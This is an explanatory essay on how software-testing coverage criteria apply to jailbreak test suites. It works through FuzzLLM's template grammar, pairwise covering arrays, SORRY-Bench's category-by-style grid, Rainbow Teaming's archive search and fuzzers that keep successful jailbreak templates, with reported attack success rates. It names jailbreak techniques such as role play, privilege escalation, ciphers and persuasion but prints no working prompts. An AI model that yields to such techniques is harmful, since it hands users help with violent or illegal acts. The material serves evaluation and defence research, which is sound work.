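# Structural coverage of jailbreak test suites: what it can and cannot certify

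## What a coverage criterion is and what a jailbreak test suite contains

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a violent crime. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around that training. A jailbreak test suite is a set of these prompts, which evaluators send to a model to count how often its answers break the rules.

No jailbreak test suite can include every prompt a user might write, so a good result means little unless the suite was thorough. Software testers have had the same problem with ordinary programs since the 1970s, and one of their tools is coverage. They list the items that tests should exercise, such as the lines of the program, and report the share the tests exercised. The rule that produces the list is a coverage criterion, and a suite that exercises everything on the list is adequate by that criterion. Researchers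 have since applied the idea to neural networks and to prompts. How useful such a measure is depends on what it counts, what a score of 100% would show, and whether suites with higher coverage find more real failures.

### Statements, branches and paths

The Python function below calculates what to charge for a restaurant meal. If the party wants to split the bill, the function divides the total by the number of people, including the host.

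```
1   def amount_due(total, guests, split):
2       people = 0
3       if guests > 0:
4           people = guests + 1
5       due = total
6       if split:
7           due = total / people
8       due = round(due, 2)
9       print(due)
10      return due
```

Line 2 should set `people` to 1, because a host who dines alone is still one person. The error in line 2 causes a problem only when there are no guests and someone asks for a split, because line 7 then divides by zero and the program crashes.

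Statement coverage is the share of statements that at least one test executes. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests produce. This program has four outcomes, since the decisions on lines 3 and 6 can each be true or false. Path coverage is the share of complete routes through the program that the tests follow, and two decisions in a row make four routes. The table shows the coverage of four small suites, with each test written as the number of guests and whether they split.

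| Suite | Statement | Branch | Path | Crash appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, yes) | 100% | 50% | 25% | no |
| (3, yes), (0, no) | 100% | 100% | 50% | no |
| (3, yes), (0, yes) | 100% | 75% | 50% | yes |
| all four combinations | 100% | 100% | 100% | yes |

A single test runs every line and produces the right answer, so it does not reveal the bug. Adding the test (0, no) brings branch coverage to 100%, but the bug is still not detected.

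One criterion subsumes another if every suite that meets it also meets the other. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a 1997 survey by Zhu, Hall and May, explains that branch coverage subsumes statement coverage because a suite that takes every branch in a program must also execute every statement. Path coverage subsumes branch coverage in the same way. Subsumption ranks criteria by how much they demand, not by how many bugs they catch. In the table, a suite with 75% branch coverage exposes the crash, while a suite with 100% misses it.

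Path coverage did expose the failure, but it is rarely practical. *Structural Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, notes that a run of n independent `if` statements has 2ⁿ paths and that a program with loops can have infinitely many. Even a suite that exercises every element may miss a fault. In one of the chapter's examples, a programmer decoding hexadecimal characters types 6 where 16 belongs. Any test in which the first digit is 0 runs the faulty line and still gets the correct result. Omissions are even harder to detect. If a specification requires the program to skip control characters and nobody wrote that code, no statement, branch or path corresponds to the gap, so structural coverage cannot reveal it. A list of jailbreak templates has the same weakness for any kind of jailbreak not on the list.

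### What counts as a coverage criterion

*Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of a coverage criterion from the software-testing researchers Ammann and Offutt: "a rule or collection of rules that impose specific test requirements" on the tests. The rules must be complete and unambiguous. A test requirement is a single item to exercise, such as line 7 of a program or the false outcome of line 3. In a jailbreak suite, it might be a prompt template or a particular pair of phrases filling two of the template's slots. In a neural network, it might be one neuron that some input has to push above a threshold.

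Kim and colleagues expect three properties of any such measure:

- Monotonicity: adding tests never lowers coverage. If suite X is contained in suite Y, then f(X) ≤ f(Y), where f is the coverage function.
- Order independence: the same tests give the same coverage in whatever order they run.
- A known upper bound: there is a maximum, normally 100%, so that testers can tell how far they have got.

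Many plausible measures of coverage are not monotone. The average distance between a suite's prompts, for example, can fall when someone adds a near-copy of an existing prompt, even though the suite still contains every prompt it had before. Monotonicity only requires that adding prompts to a suite never lowers its coverage, so a large suite can still cover less than a smaller, different one. In *Structural Testing*, one well-chosen input string executes all 18 statements of a program, while a suite of three other strings executes 17.

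Full coverage may also be impossible. Programs often contain dead code, which no input can execute, and Zhu and colleagues note that no general procedure can decide whether a given statement is dead. Testers either set a lower target, such as 90%, or justify each item they leave uncovered, as some aviation software standards require.

### Stopping rule and guide

Testers use coverage both as a stopping rule, to decide when a suite is adequate and they may stop adding tests, and as a guide to which tests to write next. For example, if line 7 has never run, they look for an input that reaches it. Zhu and colleagues describe both uses and formally define a stopping rule as a function that takes a program, its specification and a test suite, and returns true or false. A coverage percentage becomes a stopping rule once someone sets a threshold. *Structural Testing* treats the guide as more useful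 in practice.

In 1975 Goodenough and Gerhart wanted a stopping criterion so strong that any program that passed an adequate suite would be free of errors. Other researchers soon recognized that no computable criterion meets their conditions. Two decades later Zhu and colleagues still called the exact relationship between adequacy and correctness unclear.

Using coverage to guide a search for failures and using it to decide when to stop testing require separate evidence. To test coverage as a guide, a researcher can run two searches on the same budget, one steered by coverage and one not, and count the failures each finds. To test it as a stopping rule, the researcher has to show that few failures remain once coverage is full, which is a claim about inputs that nobody has run. A coverage-guided search might find twice as many failures as an unguided one and still miss most of them. Kim and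 colleagues make this distinction for the neural-network measure they review. They accept that it could steer automatic test generators but deny that it tells developers when to stop. They also separate coverage from fault-revealing capability, which is how well a suite exposes failures. They argue that a suite of only edge cases may expose many failures but cover little. Their argument is conceptual, and only experiments can show how closely coverage and fault-revealing capability are related for a given system.

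### How evaluators run a jailbreak suite

A current example comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) began with 264 seed prompts, which are harmful requests in plain wording, with 24 for each of eleven hazards such as hate, privacy and indiscriminate weapons. They sent every seed unchanged to eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Then they transformed the seeds with known jailbreak techniques, such as role-play or unusual encodings, and sent the results to the same models.

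Something then has to decide whether each answer breaks the rules. Software testers call this part the oracle, and in jailbreak testing it is the judge. It may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model. Maple and colleagues used a group of language models that score each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable, and from 0 to 2 on whether it gives usable help. For most hazards a 2 on either scale makes the answer a violation. The attack success rate (ASR) follows by division:

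ASR = (attack responses judged violating) / (attack responses evaluated)

Across all models and attacks it came to 18.65%, against 11.08% for the plain seeds.

Coverage depends only on what the tests exercised, not on whether the model's answers were acceptable, and adding a test never lowers it. The attack success rate is not a coverage measure, because it depends on the answers and falls when someone adds a prompt that the model refuses.

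The MLCommons suite is also a first example of coverage over prompts. Its designers sort jailbreaks by mechanism into eight categories, divide these into seventeen narrower types, and assign each attack to exactly one type. They implemented twelve attacks, with at least one in every category, so the suite covers 100% of the categories but at most 12 of the 17 types, or 71%. The type criterion subsumes the category criterion, and Maple and colleagues claim only category coverage. Neither percentage reflects how dangerous the categories are. Each category contributes one-eighth of the category coverage score, although attacks based on role-play and templates succeeded 35.7% of the time, those that wrap the request in a structured format 32.8%, and those in four other categories between 12.0% and 14.9%.

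### Where prompts differ from program inputs

The restaurant function always gives the same result for the same input, but a language model usually does not, because software picks each word of the answer partly at random. A prompt that fails today may therefore have passed yesterday. If a prompt has probability p of drawing a violating answer on each independent try, the chance of at least one violation in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. For p = 1%, 90 tries bring the chance to about 60%, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They also put 50 harmful requests, with no jailbreak applied, to Llama 2-7B, a small open-weight model. None succeeded with one answer per request, but with 100 answers per request at an ordinary randomness setting, a judge based on another language model found at least one success for half of them.

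The numbers for Llama 2-7B, an old model, will not carry over to current models, but the formula applies to any model that samples its answers. A suite can therefore exercise a cell, one of the groups into which a criterion divides the inputs, and miss a failure that the same prompt would have produced on a later try. For the same reason, attack success rates are comparable only when they count the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a published comparison in which one method had 392 attempts per request and the other had one.

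Judges also make many mistakes on jailbreak answers. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Hmong. Its success rate was 96.0% according to a judge that looks only for refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to the model-based judge. The researchers read the 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* reports that its own judge, checked against human labels, passed 16.4% of violating answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several model-based judges with 6,642 human-verified labels and found them on average only slightly better than chance. A first judge had already flagged all the labeled answers, so the result applies to doubtful cases, not to the easy refusals that make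 up much of a normal run.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for the resulting bias. Let α be the true rate of violations, TPR the share of real violations that the judge catches, and FPR the share of safe answers that it flags by mistake. The expected measurement is then

E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

In one example, two systems each have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. It reports 60% for one and 46% for the other because it makes a different mix of false positives and false negatives on each. The MLCommons error rates include a false positive rate of 37.9%, so even a model that never broke a rule should score 37.9%, about twice the 18.65% that the benchmark measured. The false positive and false negative rates therefore cannot both have held in the main run, perhaps because it contained more plain refusals, and readers cannot use them to correct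 the published figure. Higher coverage does not fix judge error, since a prompt covers its cell whether or not the judge classifies the response correctly.

The last difference is that some users of a model deliberately look for failures. Testers of ordinary software can weigh failures by how often customers will meet them. Zhu and colleagues describe random testing in which testers draw inputs according to expected use, so a bug that one customer in a million triggers gets little weight. Someone who wants a model to misbehave looks for that one input, and can reuse it and share it. A single failing prompt outside the suite may therefore matter more than hundreds of passing prompts inside it. Maple and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter the content, structure, order or representation of a request but sees only the model's answer. That attacker sends one prompt and cannot adapt it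 over several turns, so real attackers may be stronger than the benchmark's.

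## FuzzLLM: counting coverage over templates, constraints and questions

A coverage percentage needs a finite list of things to cover, but jailbreak prompts are free text. In *FuzzLLM*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) provided one way to make such a list. They built a fuzzer, a program that automatically generates large numbers of test inputs, that cuts known jailbreak prompts into reusable parts and recombines them. They did not report coverage, but since every prompt consists of listed parts, anyone can count the parts and combinations a suite contains.

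### Templates, constraints and questions

Each FuzzLLM prompt starts from a template, the fixed structure shared by a class of jailbreaks. The template has slots for constraints, which are phrases that express the key feature of the class, such as a character's attitude or a rule about the form of the answer. Another slot holds a question the model should refuse to answer.

Yao and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks from earlier studies into three base classes. Role play puts the request inside a story. Output constraint restricts the form of the answer. Privilege escalation directly tries to make the model drop its restrictions. Each class has its own template, and the researchers also joined the templates in pairs and all together, for a total of 2³ − 1 = 7. A joined template keeps one constraint slot for each of its classes but has only one question slot.

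The constraints came from a website that collected successful ChatGPT jailbreaks, and the paper gives their number only as "several" for each class. The researchers wrote three questions for each of eight scenarios that OpenAI's usage policies prohibited. The resulting 24 questions are a short list compared with later harm taxonomies. ChatGPT then rephrased the templates in different styles.

Suppose that each class has five constraints. Leaving the rephrasings aside, the number of possible prompts is:

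- 3 × 5 × 24 = 360 from the single-class templates
- 3 × 5² × 24 = 1,800 from the two-class templates
- 5³ × 24 = 3,000 from the three-class template

That makes 5,160 prompts. Template coverage is the share of the seven templates that appear in at least one prompt of a suite, and constraint coverage is the same share for the 15 constraints. Seven prompts, one from each template, give full template coverage but not full constraint coverage, because each class has five constraints and a slot in only four templates. One more prompt from the three-class template can supply the missing constraint of every class, so eight prompts, or 0.2% of the total, can reach 100% on both measures. Covering every question as well takes 24 prompts, since each prompt holds one question.

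### The same prompts as a grammar

Software testers have long measured coverage over inputs with a fixed structure, such as programs or web addresses. They describe the structure with a grammar, a set of rules that replace a name with fixed text, with other names or with both. FuzzLLM's prompts fit into a small one, in which a vertical bar separates alternatives:

```
Prompt     → RP | OC | PE | RP+OC | RP+PE | OC+PE | RP+OC+PE
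RP         → frame1 Role Question
OC         → frame2 Format Question
PE         → frame3 Escalation Question
RP+OC      → frame4 Role Format Question
RP+PE      → frame5 Role Escalation Question
OC+PE      → frame6 Format Escalation Question
RP+OC+PE   → frame7 Role Format Escalation Question
Role       → role1 | role2 | ... | role5
Format     → format1 | format2 | ... | format5
Escalation → esc1 | esc2 | ... | esc5
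Question   → question1 | question2 | ... | question24
```

Each alternative is one production, and this grammar has 7 + 7 + 15 + 24 = 53 productions. Production-rule coverage is the share of productions that a suite uses. The idea goes back to Purdom's *A sentence generator for testing parsers* (1972), which gives a fast algorithm for finding a small set of short sentences that uses every production at least once. Parsers are programs that work out the grammatical structure of a text. In FuzzLLM's grammar, full rule coverage means covering every template, constraint and question, so 24 prompts are enough.

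A program may treat the same element differently in different places. A calculator, for example, has to handle an addition inside a multiplication differently from one that stands alone. Havrikov and Zeller (2019), in *Systematically Covering Input Structure*, therefore proposed k-path coverage. A k-path is a chain of k symbols in which the grammar produces each symbol directly from the one before. For example, Prompt → RP+OC → Role → role3 is a chain of four. A suite's k-path coverage is the share of these chains that appear in its inputs. The number of chains grows quickly with k. The paper's small arithmetic grammar has 126 chains of two symbols and 10,247 chains of five. *Language-Based Protocol Testing* (2025) applies the measure to the messages that programs exchange over a network.

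Havrikov and Zeller count each occurrence of a name in the rules separately, so `Role` in the single-class template and `Role` in the three-class template are different symbols. Full coverage at k = 2 then requires every constraint to appear in every template with a slot for it, and every question to appear in all seven templates, which takes 7 × 24 = 168 prompts.

Raising k further changes nothing, because a path only runs downward through the grammar, from a template to one of its slots and then to the phrase in that slot. In a joined prompt, the role-play constraint and the output constraint fill separate slots, and no path goes through both. A suite can therefore have full k-path coverage for every k without testing `role3` together with `format2`.

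The evidence for k-path coverage does not carry over to language models either. Havrikov and Zeller showed that inputs chosen by their method executed more of a program's code than inputs from another grammar-based generator, and Havrikov, Kampmann and Zeller (2022) examined the link between input coverage and code coverage further in *From Input Coverage to Code Coverage*. The link makes sense for a parser, which has separate code for plus and minus signs, so tests that omit one of them leave some code unexecuted. A language model runs essentially the same code on every prompt, so researchers would have to compare grammar coverage with actual failures, which Yao and colleagues did not do.

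*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon and Chenouard, 2026) measures how far a set of tests covers the task description from which a model wrote a program. Guiding test generation with this measure revealed over 30% more faults than guiding it with ordinary code coverage. But those faults were bugs in the generated code, and the experiment did not involve refusals.

### Combinations of constraints

Combinatorial testing addresses the pairs that k-paths miss. A suite's t-way coverage is the share of all value combinations, across every choice of t slots, that appear in at least one test. When t = 2, this is called pairwise coverage. A covering array is a set of tests that contains every t-way combination. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a web page by the US standards agency NIST, describes a covering array as a matrix. Free tools generate these matrices automatically.

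FuzzLLM's three-class template has four slots: three for constraints, with five values each, and one for the question, with 24. This gives 3 × 25 = 75 pairs of constraints and 3 × 120 = 360 pairs of a constraint and a question, so pairwise coverage is the fraction of these 435 pairs that a suite includes. Each prompt contains six pairs. A suite needs at least 120 prompts to cover them all, because the role-play and question slots form 5 × 24 = 120 pairs and each prompt contains only one of those.

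In this case 120 prompts are also enough. We can number the constraints in each slot from 0 to 4 and the questions from 0 to 23. For question q, we then use the five prompts whose constraints are (i, i + q, i + 2q) modulo 5, where i runs from 0 to 4.

| Question | Constraints in the five prompts (role play, output, escalation) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 000, 111, 222, 333, 444 |
| 1 | 012, 123, 234, 340, 401 |
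| 2 | 024, 130, 241, 302, 413 |
| 3 | 031, 142, 203, 314, 420 |
| 4 | 043, 104, 210, 321, 432 |

The pattern repeats from question 5 on. In every row, each slot takes all five values, so each constraint is paired with each question. The gap between two constraint slots is q or 2q, wrapping around after 4. Over any five consecutive questions, both gaps take every value from 0 to 4, so each constraint is also paired with every constraint in the other two slots.

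These 120 prompts are 4% of the 3,000 the template can produce. They contain every pair but only 25 of the 125 possible triples of constraints. Full 3-way coverage takes 600 prompts, and 4-way coverage takes all 3,000. The next table gives the smallest suite that meets each criterion across all seven templates. For t-way coverage, the count includes every prompt from any template with fewer than t slots.

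| Criterion | Smallest suite | Share of the 5,160 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Every template | 7 | 0.1% |
| Every template and constraint | 8 | 0.2% |
| Every production rule | 24 | 0.5% |
| k-path, k = 2 or more | 168 | 3.3% |
| Pairwise within each template | 840 | 16.3% |
| 3-way within each template | 2,760 | 53.5% |

Some combinations may be impossible to satisfy, such as a constraint that asks for a single word paired with one that asks for a long speech. Testers of ordinary software write rules to exclude such cases. A small example in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) has 36 possible tests, of which 34 are valid. Full coverage then means covering every combination the tester has not excluded.

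### What eight models did in 2023

Yao and colleagues tried FuzzLLM on six open-weight models and two commercial ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. For each template they drew 300 prompts at random from the fuzzer's output and averaged the results over three draws. The table shows the attack success rates in percent. RP stands for role play, OC for output constraint and PE for privilege escalation.

| Model | RP | OC | PE | RP+OC | RP+PE | PE+OC | All three |
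|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 70.02 | 53.01 | 63.69 | 80.03 | 87.68 | 83.32 | 89.68 |
| CAMEL-13B | 81.06 | 44.32 | 66.65 | 66.05 | 89.69 | 74.03 | 82.98 |
| LLaMA-7B | 26.34 | 57.35 | 30.32 | 79.69 | 42.65 | 45.68 | 80.11 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 77.03 | 36.68 | 48.69 | 55.31 | 54.68 | 79.35 | 79.32 |
| Bloom-7B | 40.02 | 43.32 | 62.32 | 47.02 | 56.32 | 58.69 | 49.34 |
| LongChat-7B | 93.66 | 59.35 | 55.02 | 80.66 | 79.03 | 64.02 | 76.69 |
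| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.68 | 17.31 | 9.68 | 50.02 | 22.66 | 21.31 | 26.34 |
| GPT-4 | 5.48 | 6.38 | 4.03 | 38.31 | 13.35 | 9.08 | 17.69 |

These models are long out of date, and the rates do not describe any current system, but the differences between templates are still informative. GPT-4 failed on 5.48% of the role-play prompts, 6.38% of the output-constraint prompts, and 38.31% of the prompts that combined the two. If the two parts had worked independently, it would have failed on about 11.5% of the combined prompts.

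Adding more classes to a template did not always raise the failure rate. When privilege escalation was added to the other two classes, GPT-4's failure rate fell from 38.31% to 17.69%. Across the eight models, two-class templates had a higher failure rate than either of their classes alone in 16 of 24 cases. The three-class template had the highest rate on only two models, Vicuna-13B and LLaMA-7B, by at most two percentage points. Bloom-7B and LongChat-7B failed most often on a single-class template.

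Judge errors may account for some of the small numbers. Vicuna-13B labeled all the answers, and when the researchers checked its labels on its own answers by hand, 4.08% were wrong. The error rate on GPT-4's answers could be higher or lower. GPT-4's single-class rates of 4% to 6% are close to 4.08% and could consist largely of false alarms. An error rate of that size could not produce a rate of 38.31%, though the judge may have made more mistakes on some templates than on others. The judge's accuracy also depended on the form of the answer. When the researchers cut Vicuna-13B's answers off at 64 tokens instead of 256, the overall jailbreak success rate against it rose from 75.33% to 82.26%. Vicuna-13B often repeated the question before answering, and the judge flagged the repeated question as a violation.

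For GPT-4, coverage of single slots would have missed the main weakness. Fifteen prompts from the single-class templates can cover all 15 constraints, and GPT-4 failed on these kinds of prompts about 5% of the time. Requiring every template as well forces the suite to include a prompt that joins role play with an output constraint, but the eight-prompt suite has only one of the 600 such prompts that the template can produce. Pairwise coverage would require at least 120 of the 600, including every pair of constraints.

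The researchers also varied the number of prompts per template from 50 to 500. On Vicuna-13B, the overall success rate stayed between 73.37% and 76.14%, and they concluded that smaller test sets hardly affect the results. This is true of the average success rate, but coverage changes a lot over the same range. With five constraints per class, 50 random prompts from the three-class template would contain about 43% of the 435 pairs, and 300 would contain about 94%. A small suite can therefore estimate a template's success rate well without including most of the combinations that might fail.

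### How many parts a failure needs

Testers of ordinary software justify t-way testing with records of past failures. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) analyzed 329 error reports from a NASA data-management system and compared them with earlier studies. For each failure, they counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger it. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two.

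Most failures needed only a few conditions. In one of the earlier studies, tests of all pairs of settings would have exposed 97% of the faults in 109 recalled medical devices, and the most complex fault needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule. If no failure in a system needs more than t conditions, a suite with full t-way coverage will trigger every failure, but NIST notes that t-way testing cannot guarantee finding all defects.

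A device with 20 inputs and ten possible values for each has 10²⁰ combinations, but by Kuhn and colleagues' rough estimate, about 20,000 tests could cover every combination of values for any four inputs. Their argument requires variables with few distinct values and software that does not depend on complex sequences of events. It also requires a value for t, which they write that testers can never know in advance. They suggest taking it from the failure history of similar systems. Testing pairs alone is not always enough, even for ordinary software. On the planning software of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, pairwise tests found over 80% of two types of bug but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

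Jailbreaks fit these conditions poorly. A constraint slot has five values only because someone picked five phrases, and many jailbreaks are sequences of events over several turns of a conversation. One test per combination is also not enough, because a model's answers vary between tries.

Still, a failure history could show whether there is a useful limit on t. Most of the jailbreak conversations that annotators labeled for *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) used more than one technique, and role play was the most common technique in these combined attacks. Two studies from 2026 measured how combined techniques interact.

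In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) divided role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario and a closing block of instructions, and tested all eight combinations of including or omitting them on four open-weight models. Without the persona, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised the rate of harmful answers by 38.4 percentage points on average, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to the other two parts raised it by another 12.4 points. A third part can therefore matter even when two are already present, but the experiment could not show whether a fourth would, because the prompts had only three.

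In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) applied prompt transformations in sequence, testing all 132 ordered pairs of twelve transformations on 520 harmful requests and three older models. They counted a pair as successful if both transformations were still recognizable in the final prompt and the pair worked more often than either transformation alone. Only 5% to 14% of pairs succeeded, depending on the model, and no pair outperformed both of its transformations on all three models.

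In FuzzLLM's results, two-thirds of the pairings beat both of their parts. The methods explain some of the difference. FuzzLLM's joined templates keep a slot for each class, whereas in the newer study a first transformation that changed the text's format, such as obfuscation, often left no recognizable trace of the second. Bugnot and colleagues did not test longer chains because the amount of testing needed grows exponentially with length. Their results also make a failure history harder to use, since a record of which pairs worked on one model would be a poor guide to which pairs work on the next.

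GPT-4's results in 2023 raise a further problem for t-way testing. In the microwave example, the oven fails at high power and 20 minutes whatever its other settings are, so any test that includes the pair will expose the fault. The 120-prompt pairwise suite likewise assumes that a dangerous pair will cause a failure whatever else is in the prompt. It includes every pairing of a role-play constraint with an output constraint, but always alongside an escalation constraint. GPT-4 failed less than half as often when all three classes were present. A suite can therefore cover a dangerous pair only in prompts where another constraint weakens it. Testing the pair on its own would also require prompts from the two-class template.

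*Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applies combinatorial testing to the order of options in multiple-choice questions. Four options have 24 possible orders, but six are enough for any three options to appear in every relative order. In several cases GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its answer on half or more of the reordered versions. The same technique could cover the order of jailbreak transformations, which matters in *Compositional Jailbreaking* but is left out of FuzzLLM's fixed templates.

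According to *TestifAI* (2026), work on deep learning has used combinatorial testing to obtain varied inputs and coverage, not to predict how interactions change a model's behavior. None of these studies gives a value of t beyond which larger combinations stop mattering for jailbreaks. Until someone finds one, full pairwise coverage shows that a suite includes every listed pair, but it does not rule out failures that need three or more parts.

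### What the list leaves out

All these percentages depend on a list the suite's author wrote. Suppose a suite covers all 15 constraints, and the author then adds a sixth constraint to each class. Constraint coverage drops to 15 out of 18, or 83%, although neither the suite nor the model has changed. Adding a fourth base class would raise the number of templates from 7 to 15 and cut template coverage from 100% to 47%. An author can also raise coverage by deleting items from the list that the suite doesn't cover.

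The number of prompts needed also depends on how the author arranges the list. Covering all pairs within each of the seven templates takes 840 prompts. The same 5,160 prompts also fit a single frame with three constraint slots, where each slot holds one of five constraints or is empty, and at least one is filled. Pairwise coverage of this frame takes only 144 prompts. Both suites score 100%, so a report of full pairwise coverage means little unless it also gives the slots and their values.

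FuzzLLM's rephrasings do not count toward any of these measures. Two wordings of the same template fall into the same cell, so testing either one covers the cell. Kuhn and colleagues explain that testers of ordinary software group values on the assumption that if the system handles one value correctly, it will handle the rest correctly too. But a model might refuse one wording and answer another, and Yao and colleagues added rephrasing to get more variety than the fixed templates gave. Nobody can list every wording, so a criterion that counted them would have no known maximum. The questions raise the same difficulty, since three of them stand for everything a prohibited scenario might include.

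A prompt that does not fit the grammar does not affect coverage, even if it succeeds every time. The MLCommons benchmark, for instance, includes attacks that hide a request in an unusual encoding, and FuzzLLM has no template for these. *TemplateFuzz* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found failures in the markers that format a chat for the model, which grammars of this kind omit.

### Fuzzers that follow success

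Many fuzzers for ordinary software use coverage as a guide. They keep and further alter any input that reaches new code, even if the program does not crash. Later jailbreak fuzzers instead keep the inputs that succeed. *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) starts with a pool of jailbreak templates written by people. It picks a template, has a language model alter it, inserts a harmful question and sends the result to the model under test. It adds the new template to the pool only if the judge classifies the answer as harmful. Yu and colleagues note that their fuzzer has no code coverage to guide it. Shen and colleagues also steer their search by attack success rate.

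A search that keeps choosing the most successful templates soon works mostly with descendants of a few of them, and its prompts become less diverse. Yu and colleagues recognized this problem and changed the selection rule to give other templates more chances. A rule based on coverage could also keep prompts diverse, for example by favoring those that contain untested pairs of constraints, but it would need a list of constraints like FuzzLLM's. LLM-Fuzzer can instead produce templates that nobody listed beforehand. It stops when it reaches its query limit or another preset condition, and the templates it has found by then do not show how many kinds of prompt it never tried.

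## SORRY-Bench and Rainbow Teaming: coverage of harm categories and prompt styles

Many jailbreak suites sort their prompts by the kind of harm requested and the style of the request. The harm categories and styles form a grid, where one cell might hold requests about fraud written in slang. The share of cells that contain a prompt is the pairwise coverage of these two slots. FuzzLLM's templates and constraints would all belong on the style axis.

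### SORRY-Bench: 44 categories and 20 styles

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) built such a grid in *SORRY-Bench* to test how often models refuse unsafe requests. They merged the harm categories of ten earlier datasets and split broad ones, such as "illegal activities", into narrower ones. GPT-4 then sorted the old prompts into the new categories. Four of the researchers read every prompt that did not fit and decided whether to add or divide a category. They repeated this until all four agreed the list needed no more changes, ending with 44 categories.

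The earlier datasets had about three times as many prompts on fraud as on self-harm. Xie and colleagues wrote new prompts for the neglected categories so that SORRY-Bench has 440 prompts, ten in each category. This balance gives every category the same weight in the average success rate but does not affect coverage.

SORRY-Bench has 440 base prompts, all plain instructions. It also includes each prompt rewritten in 20 other styles: six writing styles, five persuasion techniques, four encodings or ciphers, and five languages other than English. Counting the plain version, the grid has 44 harm categories × 21 styles = 924 cells with ten prompts in each, so the benchmark covers 100% of the grid by design. Other researchers later used SORRY-Bench prompts to test RACC, which measures coverage inside a model.

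The next table shows how often two models from 2024 gave substantial help with unsafe requests written in some of the styles. Caesar and Atbash are simple ciphers that replace each letter with another.

| Style | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 30% | 35% |
| Question | 32% | 34% |
| Technical terms | 49% | 45% |
| Persuasion by misrepresentation | 95% | 80% |
| French | 32% | 43% |
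| Tamil | 31% | 69% |
| Caesar cipher | 46% | 2% |
| Atbash cipher | 0% | 0% |

Xie and colleagues found that most models could not read the encoded prompts and often answered with nonsense, which the researchers counted as refusal, so the zeros do not mean that the models recognized the harm and refused. The suite covers all 44 Atbash cells, but we learn little from them about what a model would do if it understood the prompts. GPT-4o coped better with the Caesar cipher and gave help more often than it did for plain instructions. Maple and colleagues suggest that encoding attacks in the MLCommons benchmark may likewise have had low success rates because models could not decode the prompts.

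Success also varied by category. Across 56 models, plain instructions involving harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes succeeded on average only 9% to 11% of the time, while most models readily gave legal advice.

### How Rainbow Teaming fills its grid

SORRY-Bench uses the same prompts for every model. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, instead search for prompts that work on one particular model. Their grid, which they call an archive, combines ten risk categories with ten attack styles and keeps one prompt per cell. A language model writes the first prompts, and the search then repeats these steps:

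1. Pick a prompt from the archive at random, and pick a different cell to aim for. The search favors cells whose current prompts work poorly.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt, first for the new cell's risk category and then for its attack style.
3. Discard the result if its wording is too close to the original.
4. Otherwise, send it to the model under test.
5. Have a judge model compare the answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. Keep whichever prompt drew the more harmful answer. If the cell is empty, the new prompt goes straight in.

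After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archive worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against two other small models.

A full archive has a prompt in every cell, but some of those prompts may not work, because a cell keeps the best attempt so far even if the model refuses it. A prompt that works shows that the model can fail in that cell, provided the judge is right, but if the prompt doesn't work, we know only that this search found nothing better in 2,000 rounds.

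The cell labels are also uncertain. The search chooses a cell before generating the prompt, and no classifier checks afterward where the prompt belongs. The categories overlap, so one prompt may suit several cells. Filling every cell gives 100% coverage even if the prompts are near-copies. When the researchers removed the similarity check in step 3, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike because the search reused effective ones across the grid.

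Archives with the same coverage can also differ greatly in how many failures they reveal. The prompts found for Mistral 7B worked 96% of the time on that model and 1% of the time on Llama 2-chat 7B, even though the researchers gave each model four chances to fail.

In another experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues made 15 archives for Llama 2-chat 7B and trained the model to refuse the prompts in 12 of them. The success rate of the 300 prompts in the other three archives fell from 92% to 0.3%. When the researchers ran the search again on the retrained model, the new archive had a 39% success rate. The old and new archives use the same 100 cells, so their coverage does not reflect this difference. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that defenses that pass fixed suites have often failed against attackers who adapt.

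### Seventeen attacks and sixteen kinds of harm

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, compared 17 published attacks on nine models, all from 2024 or earlier. They combined the usage policies of five technology companies into 16 categories and collected ten questions for each. Pairing each attack with each category gives a grid of 17 × 16 = 272 cells. Five of the attacks do not work on models that a tester can reach only through an online service, so the grid for the four models of that kind has only 192 cells.

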